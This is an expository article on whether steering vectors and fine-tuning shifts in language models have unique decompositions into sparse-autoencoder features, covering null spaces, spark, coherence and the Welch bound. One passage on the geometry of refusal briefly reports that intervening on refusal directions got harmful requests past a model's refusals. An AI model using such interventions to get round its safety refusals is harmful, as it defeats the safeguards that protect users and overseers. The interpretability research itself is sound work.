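# When a steering or fine-tuning direction has a unique decomposition into interpretable features

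## Directions, dictionaries and sparse codes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. While it runs, it stores its working state in long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers studying a model's behaviour often find a list of this kind, a vector, that is associated with the behaviour. Adding the vector to the activations might make the model more polite, for instance, or the vector might record how further training changed the model. People can't interpret such a vector directly, so researchers commonly write it as a sum of a few other vectors, each with a meaning that a person can state. A second neural network learns these vectors from the model's activations. The sum might show, for example, that "this direction is mostly flattery, with some formality". That explanation is less informative if a different sum, with different meanings, would fit equally well.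 Signal processing researchers have studied when such a sum is unique for decades, but mostly in cases where the candidate vectors are known, whereas for language models the candidates must also be learned.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. Most current models are transformers, networks made of stacked layers, and every layer adds something to each token's vector. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes one layer in simplified form:

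r_next(t) = r(t) + Attn(r)(t) + MLP(r(t))

Here r(t) is the vector at token position t as it enters the layer. The attention part, Attn, brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately. The running total r is called the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel that the parts of the network read from and write to. Each part writes by adding a vector to the stream. Even a single MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. So it is natural to ask which sum a given vector came from.

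The possible values of r make up the activation space, which has d dimensions (768 in a small model such as Pythia-160M, thousands in larger ones). Its individual coordinates have no special meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why with a thought experiment about word vectors, which also applies to the residual stream. Applying any invertible matrix M to all the vectors, and its inverse to the weights that read them, changes the coordinates but not what the model computes. So if this space represents meanings, it represents them as directions, which researchers have to find.

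### Steering vectors and fine-tuning shifts

A steering vector is a direction v that researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model runs, replacing a with a + αv, where the number α sets the strength. The usual way to get one is a difference of means. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, describe a popular version that uses multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the answer that does not, and the letters (A) and (B) are assigned at random. The researcher reads the activation at the answer letter in both cases, subtracts, and averages over all n questions:

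v = (1/n) Σ [a(question, answer with the behaviour) − a(question, answer without it)]

The subtraction largely cancels what the two prompts share, such as the topic and the wording of the question. Averaging then reduces the effect of quirks in individual questions, but it doesn't remove other differences that run through the whole set. For example, if the answers that show the behaviour are also longer, v will contain something about length.

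Besides taking a difference of means, one can find a steering vector by starting from an arbitrary vector and adjusting it by gradient descent until the steered model produces the wanted outputs. Hewitt (2026) argues in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that vectors found this way steer better.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of texts. To see what it did inside, run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same input x and subtract the activations at the same layer and token position:

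δ(x) = a_fine-tuned(x) − a_original(x)

Every input gives one such difference. The fine-tuning shift summarizes these differences, either as their mean or as the few directions along which they vary most. The choice matters because if fine-tuning pushed activations one way on medical questions and the opposite way on everything else, the mean could be close to zero even though the model had changed a great deal. Subtraction only works if the two models share coordinates, which they roughly do because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights. Two models trained separately from scratch would differ by an arbitrary matrix like M above, so the difference between their activations would be meaningless.

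A steering vector comes from comparing one model on two sets of prompts, while a fine-tuning shift comes from comparing two models on one set. The algebra below applies to both, so we write either one as a direction v.

### Writing a direction as a sum

Put K candidate directions side by side as the columns of a matrix D with d rows. D is the dictionary, and each column, scaled to length one, is an atom. A decomposition of v is then

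v = Dz + e

The vector z lists K coefficients, one per atom. It is a sparse code if at most k of them are nonzero, for some k much smaller than K. The atoms with nonzero coefficients are its support. The residual e is the part of v that these atoms do not reconstruct, and it is unrelated to the residual stream. A person explains v by listing the concepts that people have assigned to the atoms in the support.

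Dictionaries for language models nearly always have many more atoms than the space has dimensions. The reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions (Elhage et al., 2022). A feature here is, loosely, a property of the input that the network tracks. At most d directions can be perpendicular in d dimensions, so features can avoid overlap only if there are no more than d of them, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes for a toy model. But the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d.

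Overlap has a price. Suppose features with unit directions w₁, w₂, … are present at strengths x₁, x₂, …, so that the activation is their weighted sum. Reading off feature i by projecting onto its direction gives

xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ, summed over all j other than i

The second term is interference. If each feature is absent from most inputs, most of the xⱼ are zero and the interference stays small, so the benefit of packing many rare features into a few dimensions can outweigh it.

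Superposition is a hypothesis about real models, and it drew heavy criticism in late 2026. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the neurons with jumbled meanings that first persuaded the field have more ordinary causes. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also make the case for studying neurons directly. These criticisms concern MLP neurons, whereas the directions at issue here are in the residual stream. One can accept the criticism for MLP neurons without accepting it for the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects this kind of compression in the residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*,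 observe that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through a low-dimensional stream. K would also exceed d in a dictionary made of the vectors that neurons write, since a single MLP layer typically has several times d neurons.

When a dictionary has more atoms than the space has dimensions, any direction it can reconstruct exactly has infinitely many decompositions. Take a two-dimensional space with three atoms: "formality" at (1, 0), "politeness" at (0, 1), and "customer-service tone" halfway between them at (0.71, 0.71). The direction v = (1, 1) is one part formality plus one part politeness. It is also 1.41 parts customer-service tone, or half a part each of formality and politeness plus 0.71 parts customer-service tone. These belong to a continuous family of mixtures that all reconstruct v with zero residual. In a realistic case with 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, the family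 of exact solutions has at least 3,328 dimensions. Since all the solutions reconstruct the direction equally well, choosing one requires another rule. The rule in general use is sparsity, which means preferring the code with the fewest atoms. For (1, 1), that code is customer-service tone alone.

It does not always settle it. The direction v = (2, 1) needs two atoms, and there are three ways to pick them:

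- 2 × formality + 1 × politeness
- 1 × formality + 1.41 × customer-service tone
- 2.83 × customer-service tone − 1 × politeness

All three are exact and equally sparse. An auditor would report that the model had become more polite in some respect if they saw only the first, but less polite if they saw only the last.

The equation also assumes that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Hewitt disputes both assumptions as a general guide to how language models treat directions. Where that criticism holds, a sum can equal v exactly and still explain its effects poorly.

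### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

The standard tool for learning D is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that turns an activation into a sparse code and then rebuilds the activation from the code. The SAE is trained on activations collected from one place in the language model as the model processes a large body of text.

The first half, the encoder, computes

z = σ(W(a − b) + c)

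The encoder first subtracts a bias b, a typical activation, so that the atoms only have to account for deviations from it. Multiplying by the matrix W, which has one row per atom, then gives each atom a score. A second bias, c, makes each atom easier or harder to activate, and the sparsity rule σ sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as â = Dz + b, where the columns of D are the dictionary. Designs vary in which biases they keep. The generic SAE that Mayne and colleagues describe has one bias in the encoder and another in the decoder, while the TopK design in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) drops c and uses the same b in both.

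Two sparsity rules are common. ReLU replaces every negative score with zero. That alone does not make a code sparse, so training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

A larger λ gives fewer active atoms and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also requires the atoms to have a fixed length. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling an atom's length and halving its coefficient. TopK keeps the k largest scores and discards the rest, so training needs only the reconstruction error. TopK gives every token the same number of atoms, while under ReLU the number varies. In their standard forms, both rules allow only nonnegative coefficients.

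Training starts from random numbers and adjusts W, D and the biases by gradient descent. Nelson and colleagues follow a recipe that initially sets b to the geometric median of the data (a kind of average that extreme values affect little), starts the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder, and adds a loss term to stop atoms from becoming permanently inactive. For a language model, they train on 512 million tokens. Researchers attach concepts to atoms only after training, typically by looking at the texts on which an atom's coefficient is largest. The training objective does not measure meaning, so Zhao treats an SAE as a source of proposed features that still need semantic and causal tests.

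The SAE learned to code activations, while v is a difference between activations, and that changes the algebra. If a₁ ≈ Dz₁ + b and a₂ ≈ Dz₂ + b, then

a₁ − a₂ ≈ D(z₁ − z₂)

The bias cancels in the subtraction, so v = Dz + e has no bias term. The coefficients of z can now be negative, and its support can grow. Two codes with k atoms each can differ in up to 2k places, and averaging over many pairs of prompts can add more. So v need not be sparse just because activations are, and anyone who looks for a code of v with only a few atoms is making a new assumption about v.

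Given D, we can obtain z by running the encoder once, which takes little compute, or by searching for the code with at most k atoms that leaves the smallest residual. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, there are more than 10⁹⁶ possible supports, so practical searches are also approximate. The two methods can return different codes for the same v.

### Four questions in the word "unique"

Someone who calls a decomposition unique could mean any of four things.

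A difference of means always gives exactly one vector v, but another vector might have the same effect on the model's behaviour. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, produces the same outputs across all prompts and steering strengths. If v is not identifiable, its decomposition explains only one of many vectors with the same effect.

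A given dictionary D determines the code for a given direction v if no other code with as few or fewer atoms fits v as well. In the three-atom example, another such code exists for (2, 1) but not for (1, 1), so uniqueness can depend on the direction as well as the dictionary.

*Does training fix the dictionary?* Here only the activations, the SAE's design and the training recipe stay the same. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs, given unlimited data, produce nearly the same atoms and codes. They ignore the order and signs of the atoms, since neither affects what the dictionary can express.

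We can test only indirectly whether a dictionary's atoms match the features a model uses. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" seem to be features, whereas "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures. Geometry alone cannot distinguish these pairs, because both span the same plane. Nor does anyone have the true list of a real model's features to check a dictionary against, which Nelson and colleagues give as their reason for measuring agreement between runs instead. The main indirect evidence comes from changing an atom's coefficient and observing whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts.

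A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. Even if behaviour singled out v = (2, 1) exactly, v would still have three equally sparse codes in the dictionary above. If the dictionary consists of d perpendicular atoms, every direction has exactly one code. But rotating all the atoms together produces another dictionary in which every direction has exactly one code, though a different one, so the uniqueness of the code gives no reason to prefer either dictionary. A dictionary that comes out the same from every training run can also be wrong about the model. Zhao gives the case of two features that always occur together in the training activations, which no method that works from reconstruction alone can reliably separate. Every run might then merge the two into a single atom, and comparing the runs would not reveal the error.

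## Whether behaviour determines the direction

If other vectors would change the model's behaviour in the same way as a steering vector v, a decomposition of v explains only one of many candidates. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that there are always infinitely many such vectors.

### The null-space argument

The argument is about logits, the scores that a model assigns to every possible next token. Let o(x, v, α) be the list of logits on prompt x after someone adds αv to the activation at one layer. The later layers turn activations into logits by a complicated nonlinear computation, but for a small enough push a matrix approximates it:

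o(x, v, α) ≈ o(x, 0, 0) + αJ(x)v

The matrix J(x) is the Jacobian. It has one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per dimension of the activation space, and each entry is the rate at which one logit changes as one coordinate of the activation changes. The vectors that J(x) sends to zero form its null space. If v₀ is one of them, then

J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v + J(x)v₀ = J(x)v

To this approximation, steering with v + βv₀ gives the same logits for every number β, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. Venkatesh and Kurapath illustrate this with a J that keeps the first two coordinates of a three-dimensional vector and drops the third. Under that J, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) have the same effect, though they are nearly perpendicular.

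The algebra is right, but it applies only if J has a nonzero vector in its null space. It may not have one, because a language model's vocabulary has far more tokens than its activation space has dimensions, so J has more rows than columns. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that J has a low *effective* rank, a weaker property which means that J shrinks most directions a great deal. If J(x)v₀ is small but not zero, v + v₀ may be indistinguishable from v in practice, but v + 1000v₀ probably won't be. The linear approximation also gets worse as the steering gets stronger, and Venkatesh and Kurapath leave the full nonlinear case to future work.

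### A different Jacobian for every prompt

Equivalent vectors must give the same outputs on every prompt. Because J(x) changes with x, a v₀ that has no effect on one prompt may have a large effect on another. Suppose J drops the third coordinate on one prompt and the second coordinate on another. Either prompt alone leaves one coordinate of v undetermined, but together they determine all three.

Real models have null directions that vary with the prompt in this way. Llama and Qwen models rescale the last layer's output to a standard length before computing the logits, so making that vector longer or shorter barely changes them. At the last layer, J(x) therefore maps the activation itself almost exactly to zero. Each prompt has a different activation, and so a different null direction.

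Venkatesh and Kurapath stack the Jacobians of many prompts into one tall matrix, whose null space contains only the vectors that every prompt's Jacobian sends to zero. They assume that all the Jacobians have the same null space, so adding prompts doesn't shrink it. In their illustration, Qwen responds to the same 139 dimensions on every prompt, but they did not compute Jacobians on different prompts and compare them. Their proof therefore shows that a single prompt leaves v undetermined if its Jacobian has a null space. It is still open whether a large and varied set of prompts does too.

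### What the steering experiments compared

They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 16 of 32 and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at layer 18 of 36 on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, v was the mean difference over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as a request for a professional email and a request for a text to a friend. Classifiers then scored the steered text for the trait from 0 to 1.

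Venkatesh and Kurapath's main test compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. They used 100 test prompts, and two independent samples of that size would give a d of about 0.11 on average by chance. So the added vectors had little or no detectable effect on the scores.

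That is limited evidence, because the added vectors had length one and the paper does not give the length of v. The cosine similarity between v and v plus a perpendicular unit vector is ‖v‖/√(‖v‖² + 1). If v has length 1, this is 0.71 and the test compares two clearly different directions. If v has length 10, it is 0.995 and the test compares two nearly identical vectors.

How strongly v steers also matters, because two vectors that both do almost nothing will look equivalent. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot trait scores for strengths from 0 to 3, but they give no effect size for steering compared with no steering. The abstract of a workshop version, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, reports that the perturbed vectors keep 95–100% of the original "steering efficacy", but that figure is hard to interpret without the size of the original effect.

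A second experiment raises the same doubt. It compared the mean difference with a vector from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most. Over the ten combinations of model and trait, the cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet Cohen's d between the scores of the resulting texts stayed below 0.27. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that very different directions can have the same effect. But PCA does not determine which way along the line to steer. Three of the ten cosines are negative, so the PCA vectors' signs were not chosen to match the mean differences. Unless they were chosen by their effect, strong steering should sometimes have pushed the trait the wrong way and produced a large difference in scores. The differences were small, as one would expect if neither vector changed the scores much.

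The most direct evidence, from the logits, counts against equivalence. In this test, the perpendicular vector had the same length as v. Adding it to v moved the logits by 54 to 105 percent of the distance that v alone had moved them. For truthfulness on Qwen, v moved the logits by 113 units, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them by another 118.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison. The logits under v are closer to those under v plus the perpendicular vector than to those under an unrelated random vector, and the ratio of the two distances is 0.67–0.73 on Qwen and 0.47–0.68 on Llama. Geometry alone explains most of this, because two unrelated vectors of length L are about 1.41L apart, whereas v and v plus a perpendicular vector of length L are only L apart. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 0.71. We would expect Llama's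 lower ratios if v moves its logits more than a random vector of the same length does.

So the outputs do change, even where the trait score does not. A trait score reduces a whole text to one number, and to first order that number depends on only one direction in the d-dimensional activation space. Changes in the other d − 1 dimensions do not affect it. An auditor who knows only that a vector raised the politeness score therefore can't work out which vector it was, whatever the null space of J is.

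### The size of the null space

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that the null space takes up about 94 percent of Llama's activation space and 86 to 88 percent of Qwen's. They based these figures on the covariance matrix of activations collected on 200 prompts, not on J. The matrix had 57 to 63 singular values above 0.01 for Llama and 116 to 139 for Qwen. This method measures where activations vary on those prompts, but later layers could still respond strongly to a push in a direction where the activations did not vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified that the null space of the covariance matrix coincides with that of J.

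The number of prompts also limits the count. Two hundred activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so with one activation per prompt, at least 95 percent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look empty whatever the model was like. The paper's percentages don't match its counts either, since 57 out of 4,096 leaves 98.6 percent. An earlier version of the paper estimated that only 20 to 25 percent of a random vector can't be determined from outputs. I would not rely on these estimates.

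### Assumptions that might restore uniqueness

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* lists four assumptions that would make the vector identifiable again: statistical independence, sparsity, validation across several environments, and consistency across layers. The appendix to an earlier version of the full paper makes a weaker claim, that one can recover the underlying concepts up to an invertible transformation, given enough varied sets of prompts and a stable link from activations to outputs. Such a transformation can mix politeness with formality, so this result does not single out a direction for either.

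A vector in the null space at one layer is still in the null space when it reaches the next. This contradicts the appendix's argument for cross-layer consistency, which holds that such a vector will usually leave the null space, so that checking several layers would expose it. The Jacobian at one layer is the next layer's Jacobian multiplied by the map between the two layers. If the product sends v₀ to zero, the next layer's Jacobian must send the image of v₀ under that map to zero. Comparing the later activations could distinguish v from v + v₀, but comparing outputs could not.

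Sparsity would mean choosing the equivalent vector that needs the fewest atoms, and that choice depends on the dictionary. The current version of the paper tests neither independence nor sparsity as a remedy.

### Directions that come from measurement

The null-space argument applies most directly when someone infers a vector from behaviour. For example, *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* adjusts a vector to make a chosen reply more or less probable on one prompt. In the linear approximation, each step of gradient descent is a combination of the rows of J, which are perpendicular to the null space. Gradient descent therefore doesn't change the starting vector's null-space component, and starting vectors that differ in that component give different results.

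A fine-tuning shift is different because the researcher measures it from the activations. Each difference δ(x) is a fact about the two models, including any part that doesn't affect the output. An auditor might spend time explaining atoms that have no bearing on behaviour, but fine-tuning did change them.

The auditor still has to choose which shift to explain, because there is one for every input, token position and layer. Suppose that at one layer δ(x) = m + s(x)u, where m and u are fixed perpendicular vectors and the number s(x) averages zero over the prompts. The mean shift is then m, while PCA on the deviations from the mean gives u, so two auditors with the same data could decompose perpendicular directions without either making a mistake. On another set of prompts, where s(x) averages 3, the mean shift would be m + 3u. Both summaries are also commonly used for steering vectors. *Creating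 Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one standard method that averages the differences and another that takes their first principal component. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues instead keep the individual shifts and learn a dictionary from them in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*.

The shift changes again at the next layer, by the difference between what that layer adds in one model and what it adds in the other. Steering vectors also change with depth. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), the similarity between vectors for different output languages varies from layer to layer.

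### How much extracted directions vary

Some of the variation is sampling noise, which more data reduces. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when a vector is the difference between the mean of a fixed set of examples and the mean of a random sample of size N, its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many samples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) compared vectors from random subsets of 500 contrast pairs with the vector from all 500, for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures slightly overstate the convergence, because each subset is part of the set it is compared with.

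Changing the form of the prompts has a much larger effect. Braun tried seven forms, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples, or the answer itself. For the same behaviour, the resulting vectors had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Part of the reason is token position. Braun read the activation at the answer when the prompt included it, and otherwise just before the model would give one. More data would not bring these vectors together, because each form converges to its own direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that with 200 to 500 samples, vectors from the same prompt form have cosines above 0.99 with one another.

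The seven kinds of vector steered about equally well on average, and here their effects were measured against no steering. This is better evidence than Venkatesh and Kurapath's trait scores that different directions can produce similar behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one kind of vector were usually easy to steer with the others, but Braun found much weaker and sometimes negative correlations between the vectors' effects on individual prompts. One could therefore distinguish many of these vectors by their outputs. Steering also pushed about a third of the test samples the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3 to 50 percent across behaviours.

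Braun attributes much of this unreliability to variation in direction among the individual differences that go into the mean. If they all pointed the same way, their average length would equal the length of their mean. Their average length was around twice that of the mean for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times for the least steerable. Since the differences within a dataset had similar lengths, a ratio of two corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5 between a single difference and the mean, or an angle of roughly 60 degrees. So even a steering vector that works well can poorly describe what happens on an individual prompt.

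Braun also found that steering works better when activations with and without the behaviour are well separated along v. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that separation predicts success poorly, and that more examples improved steering even as the raw difference between the two groups shrank. The results may be compatible, because Braun's measure divides the difference between the groups by their spread.

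A steering vector can also stay nearly the same when the features and connections used to build it change. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors by averaging SAE decoder directions from a circuit, a set of connected features across layers. Two different samples of contrast examples for sycophancy on Gemma-2-2B gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, but only 58 percent of the connections found in either circuit appeared in both. Because each vector averages many features, it doesn't show which connections were in its circuit.

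### Several directions for one behaviour

A behaviour may also involve more than one direction inside the model. A decomposition of the mean difference then describes either a mixture of those directions or only one of them. Researchers have studied this most closely for refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

Several perpendicular vectors can all affect refusal even if refusal depends on a single direction g, so finding them doesn't show that it depends on more than one. Up to eleven mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 0.3 with g, because their squared cosines can't add up to more than 1. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore applies a stricter test, looking for directions such that removing one from the activations barely affects how the others are represented. The search found several, and intervening on them got harmful requests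 past refusal significantly more often than intervening on random vectors. The success rate fell as the search went on, either because the added constraints made it harder or because the model has only a few such directions. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) finds refusal directions that are strongly aligned with each other, and interprets them as points on one curved surface.

The number of directions also depends on which prompts the researchers use. *Minionese* (2026) compares refusal across languages in three models by measuring how far each direction separates harmful from harmless requests. The separation falls steeply after the first direction, and the paper concludes that refusal across languages is effectively one-dimensional. The remaining directions work for only some languages. In Aya, for example, the second direction reverses the harmful and harmless sides for Japanese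 and Korean requests.

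## When a known dictionary allows only one sparse decomposition

Suppose we know the direction v and the dictionary D, and a few atoms of D add up to v exactly. Could a different set of equally few atoms also add up to v? This is a linear algebra problem, and signal processing researchers solved much of it in the early 2000s.

The three-atom dictionary from earlier shows where rival codes come from. Write e₁ for formality, e₂ for politeness and f = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 for customer-service tone. In this notation, the three equally short codes for (2, 1) are

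2e₁ + e₂ = e₁ + √2f = 2√2f − e₂

These atoms are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them with coefficients that are not all zero gives the zero vector, in this case e₁ + e₂ − √2f = 0. Subtracting its coefficients from the first code gives the second code, and subtracting them again gives the third. Two different codes for the same direction always differ by the coefficients of such a combination, because if Dz = v and Dz′ = v, then D(z − z′) = 0. So if only large sets of atoms are dependent, no direction can have two short codes.

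### Spark

The spark of a dictionary, a term coined by Donoho and Elad, is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) shows that if a code for v uses fewer than spark/2 atoms, every other code for v uses more atoms than that one.

To prove uniqueness, suppose z and z′ are different codes for the same v, with k and k′ atoms. Their difference has at most k + k′ nonzero coefficients, and D maps it to zero, so the corresponding atoms are linearly dependent. Any dependent set contains at least spark(D) atoms, so k + k′ ≥ spark(D). If k < spark(D)/2, every other code for v therefore uses more than spark(D)/2 atoms.

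In the three-atom dictionary, no two atoms are parallel but the three together are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. One-atom codes are therefore unique, but the theorem doesn't guarantee uniqueness for two-atom codes. No theorem could guarantee it for every direction with a two-atom code. As Candes and Tao point out in *Decoding by Linear Programming* (2004), if a nontrivial combination of a few atoms equals zero, moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two short codes for the same vector.

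The inequality k + k′ ≥ spark also implies that any alternative to a k-atom decomposition must use at least spark − k atoms. If k is less than spark/2, every alternative is longer, so an auditor can confirm that a proposed code is the sparsest by counting its atoms, without the search through alternatives that such a proof normally requires.

That assumes someone knows the spark. Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, proved that computing it is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly for every dictionary unless P = NP. Researchers had long stated this as fact, mostly without proof. Tillmann and Pfetsch convert a graph into a dictionary with one atom per edge, so that a minimal dependent set of a certain size exists exactly when the graph contains a clique, a group of vertices all joined to one another.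 Finding cliques is a standard hard problem. A particular dictionary may still allow a shortcut, but showing by brute force that 40-atom codes are unique in a dictionary of 4,096 atoms would require testing more than 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 atoms.

### Mutual coherence

The mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, gives a lower bound on the spark. It is easy to compute, since 4,096 atoms require only about 8.4 million dot products.

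To see the connection, suppose that p atoms d₁, …, d_p are dependent, with Σ hᵢdᵢ = 0 and every hᵢ nonzero. Take the dot product of this equation with one of the atoms, dⱼ. Since dⱼ has length one,

hⱼ = −Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ) hᵢ, summed over all i other than j

Each dot product is at most μ in size. Writing H for the sum of all the |hᵢ|, we get |hⱼ| ≤ μ(H − |hⱼ|), or (1 + μ)|hⱼ| ≤ μH. Adding this up over the p atoms gives (1 + μ)H ≤ pμH, so p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and a code with k atoms is unique whenever

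k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

The earliest uniqueness results covered only dictionaries made by joining two orthonormal bases (sets of d perpendicular unit vectors). Gribonval and Nielsen extended them to general dictionaries in *Sparse representations in unions of bases*. Work on language models often states the condition as a bound on coherence, μ < 1/(2k − 1). Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) prove it in that form in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*.

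For the three atoms above, μ is 0.71, so the lower bound on the spark, 1 + 1/μ, is 2.41. The spark is a whole number, so it must be at least 3, which is its true value. Coherence bounds can also be exact for bigger dictionaries. *An Open Problem on Sparse Representations in Unions of Bases* (Shen et al., 2021) constructs unions of several orthonormal bases whose spark is exactly as small as the coherence bounds allow. A better general bound would therefore need more information than μ provides.

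### The restricted isometry property

Coherence compares atoms two at a time. Candes and Tao introduced a condition on larger sets, now known as the restricted isometry property (RIP). For each number s, let δₛ be the smallest number such that

(1 − δₛ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s atoms. If the atoms were perpendicular, Dz would have exactly the same length as z and δₛ would be zero. A small δₛ means that every set of s atoms behaves almost as if its members were perpendicular.

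If δ₂ₖ is below 1, codes with k atoms are unique. The difference h between two such codes for the same vector has at most 2k nonzero coefficients, and Dh = 0. The left-hand inequality then gives (1 − δ₂ₖ)‖h‖² ≤ 0, so h is zero. Requiring only δₖ < 1 is not enough. In the three-atom dictionary, δ₂ is 0.71, but two-atom codes are not unique because δ₃ is 1.

RIP adds little to the spark as a test of uniqueness, but it also measures how close a dictionary comes to allowing two sparse codes for the same vector. If two unit-length atoms a and b have cosine 0.97, the code with coefficients +1 and −1 has squared length 2, but a − b has squared length only 0.06. The atoms are independent, so exact codes made from them are unique, but a tiny change in v can change the code a lot, which matters whenever there is a residual.

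RIP is no easier to check than the spark. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing δₛ is NP-hard. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) gives a separate proof by rescaling a dictionary so that it satisfies RIP at size s, with a constant just below 1, exactly when its spark exceeds s. A fast way to certify RIP would therefore also be a fast way to check whether the spark exceeds s. Hu and colleagues use the computable estimate δₛ ≤ (s − 1)μ, but setting s = 2k gives the coherence condition again.

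Candes and Tao proved that random Gaussian dictionaries very probably satisfy a stricter version of the condition, under which an efficient algorithm can find the code. But with twice as many atoms as dimensions, their explicit guarantee covers only codes that use at most 0.023 percent of the atoms, which is less than one atom in a dictionary of 4,096. They describe these figures as overly pessimistic.

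### How low coherence can go

K atoms in d dimensions can't all be perpendicular if K exceeds d, so μ has a minimum. *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* states it as the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √[(K − d) / (d(K − 1))]

Averaging the squared cosines between different atoms gives a lower bound on the largest one. The K-by-K table of cosines between atoms has 1s on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to K. Because the atoms lie in d dimensions, at most d of those eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least K²/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared cosines in the table. Subtracting the K ones on the diagonal leaves at least K²/d − K for the other K(K − 1) entries. Their average is therefore at least (K − d)/(d(K − 1)), and the largest squared cosine must be at least as large as the average.

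With 768 dimensions and 4,096 atoms, the coherence μ is at least 0.0325. Coherence can therefore guarantee uniqueness only for codes of at most 15 atoms, even if the dictionary was designed solely to minimize μ. The earlier example with a dictionary of this size used 40 atoms. Guaranteeing uniqueness there would require μ below 1/79, or about 0.013, which is less than half the minimum.

The gap is wider in the SAE that Mayne and colleagues used to study steering vectors. It has 16,384 atoms for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. By the Welch bound, μ is at least 0.0193, so coherence can guarantee uniqueness only for decompositions with at most 26 atoms. This SAE uses 173 on a typical token, and the difference between two such codes may use even more atoms.

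Once K is several times d, adding more atoms to the dictionary barely changes the limit on k, which stays close to half the square root of d. A model with four times as many dimensions therefore has a limit only about twice as high.

### Coherence in released autoencoders

SAEs aren't trained to reach the Welch bound, and if even one pair of atoms has a cosine of 1/3 or more in absolute value, the formula guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1.

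Mayne and colleagues report a pair of features in their SAE with a cosine of −0.82. If this is the cosine between two atoms, the coherence limit is 1.1, which allows only one atom. They don't specify whether they compared the features' decoder vectors, which are the atoms, or their encoder vectors. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the cosine between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors, and found an average of about 0.8 in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and much less in SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. If Mayne and colleagues compared encoder vectors, and each was 37 degrees from its atom (a cosine of 0.8), the cosine between the two atoms could be anything from −1 to about +0.3.

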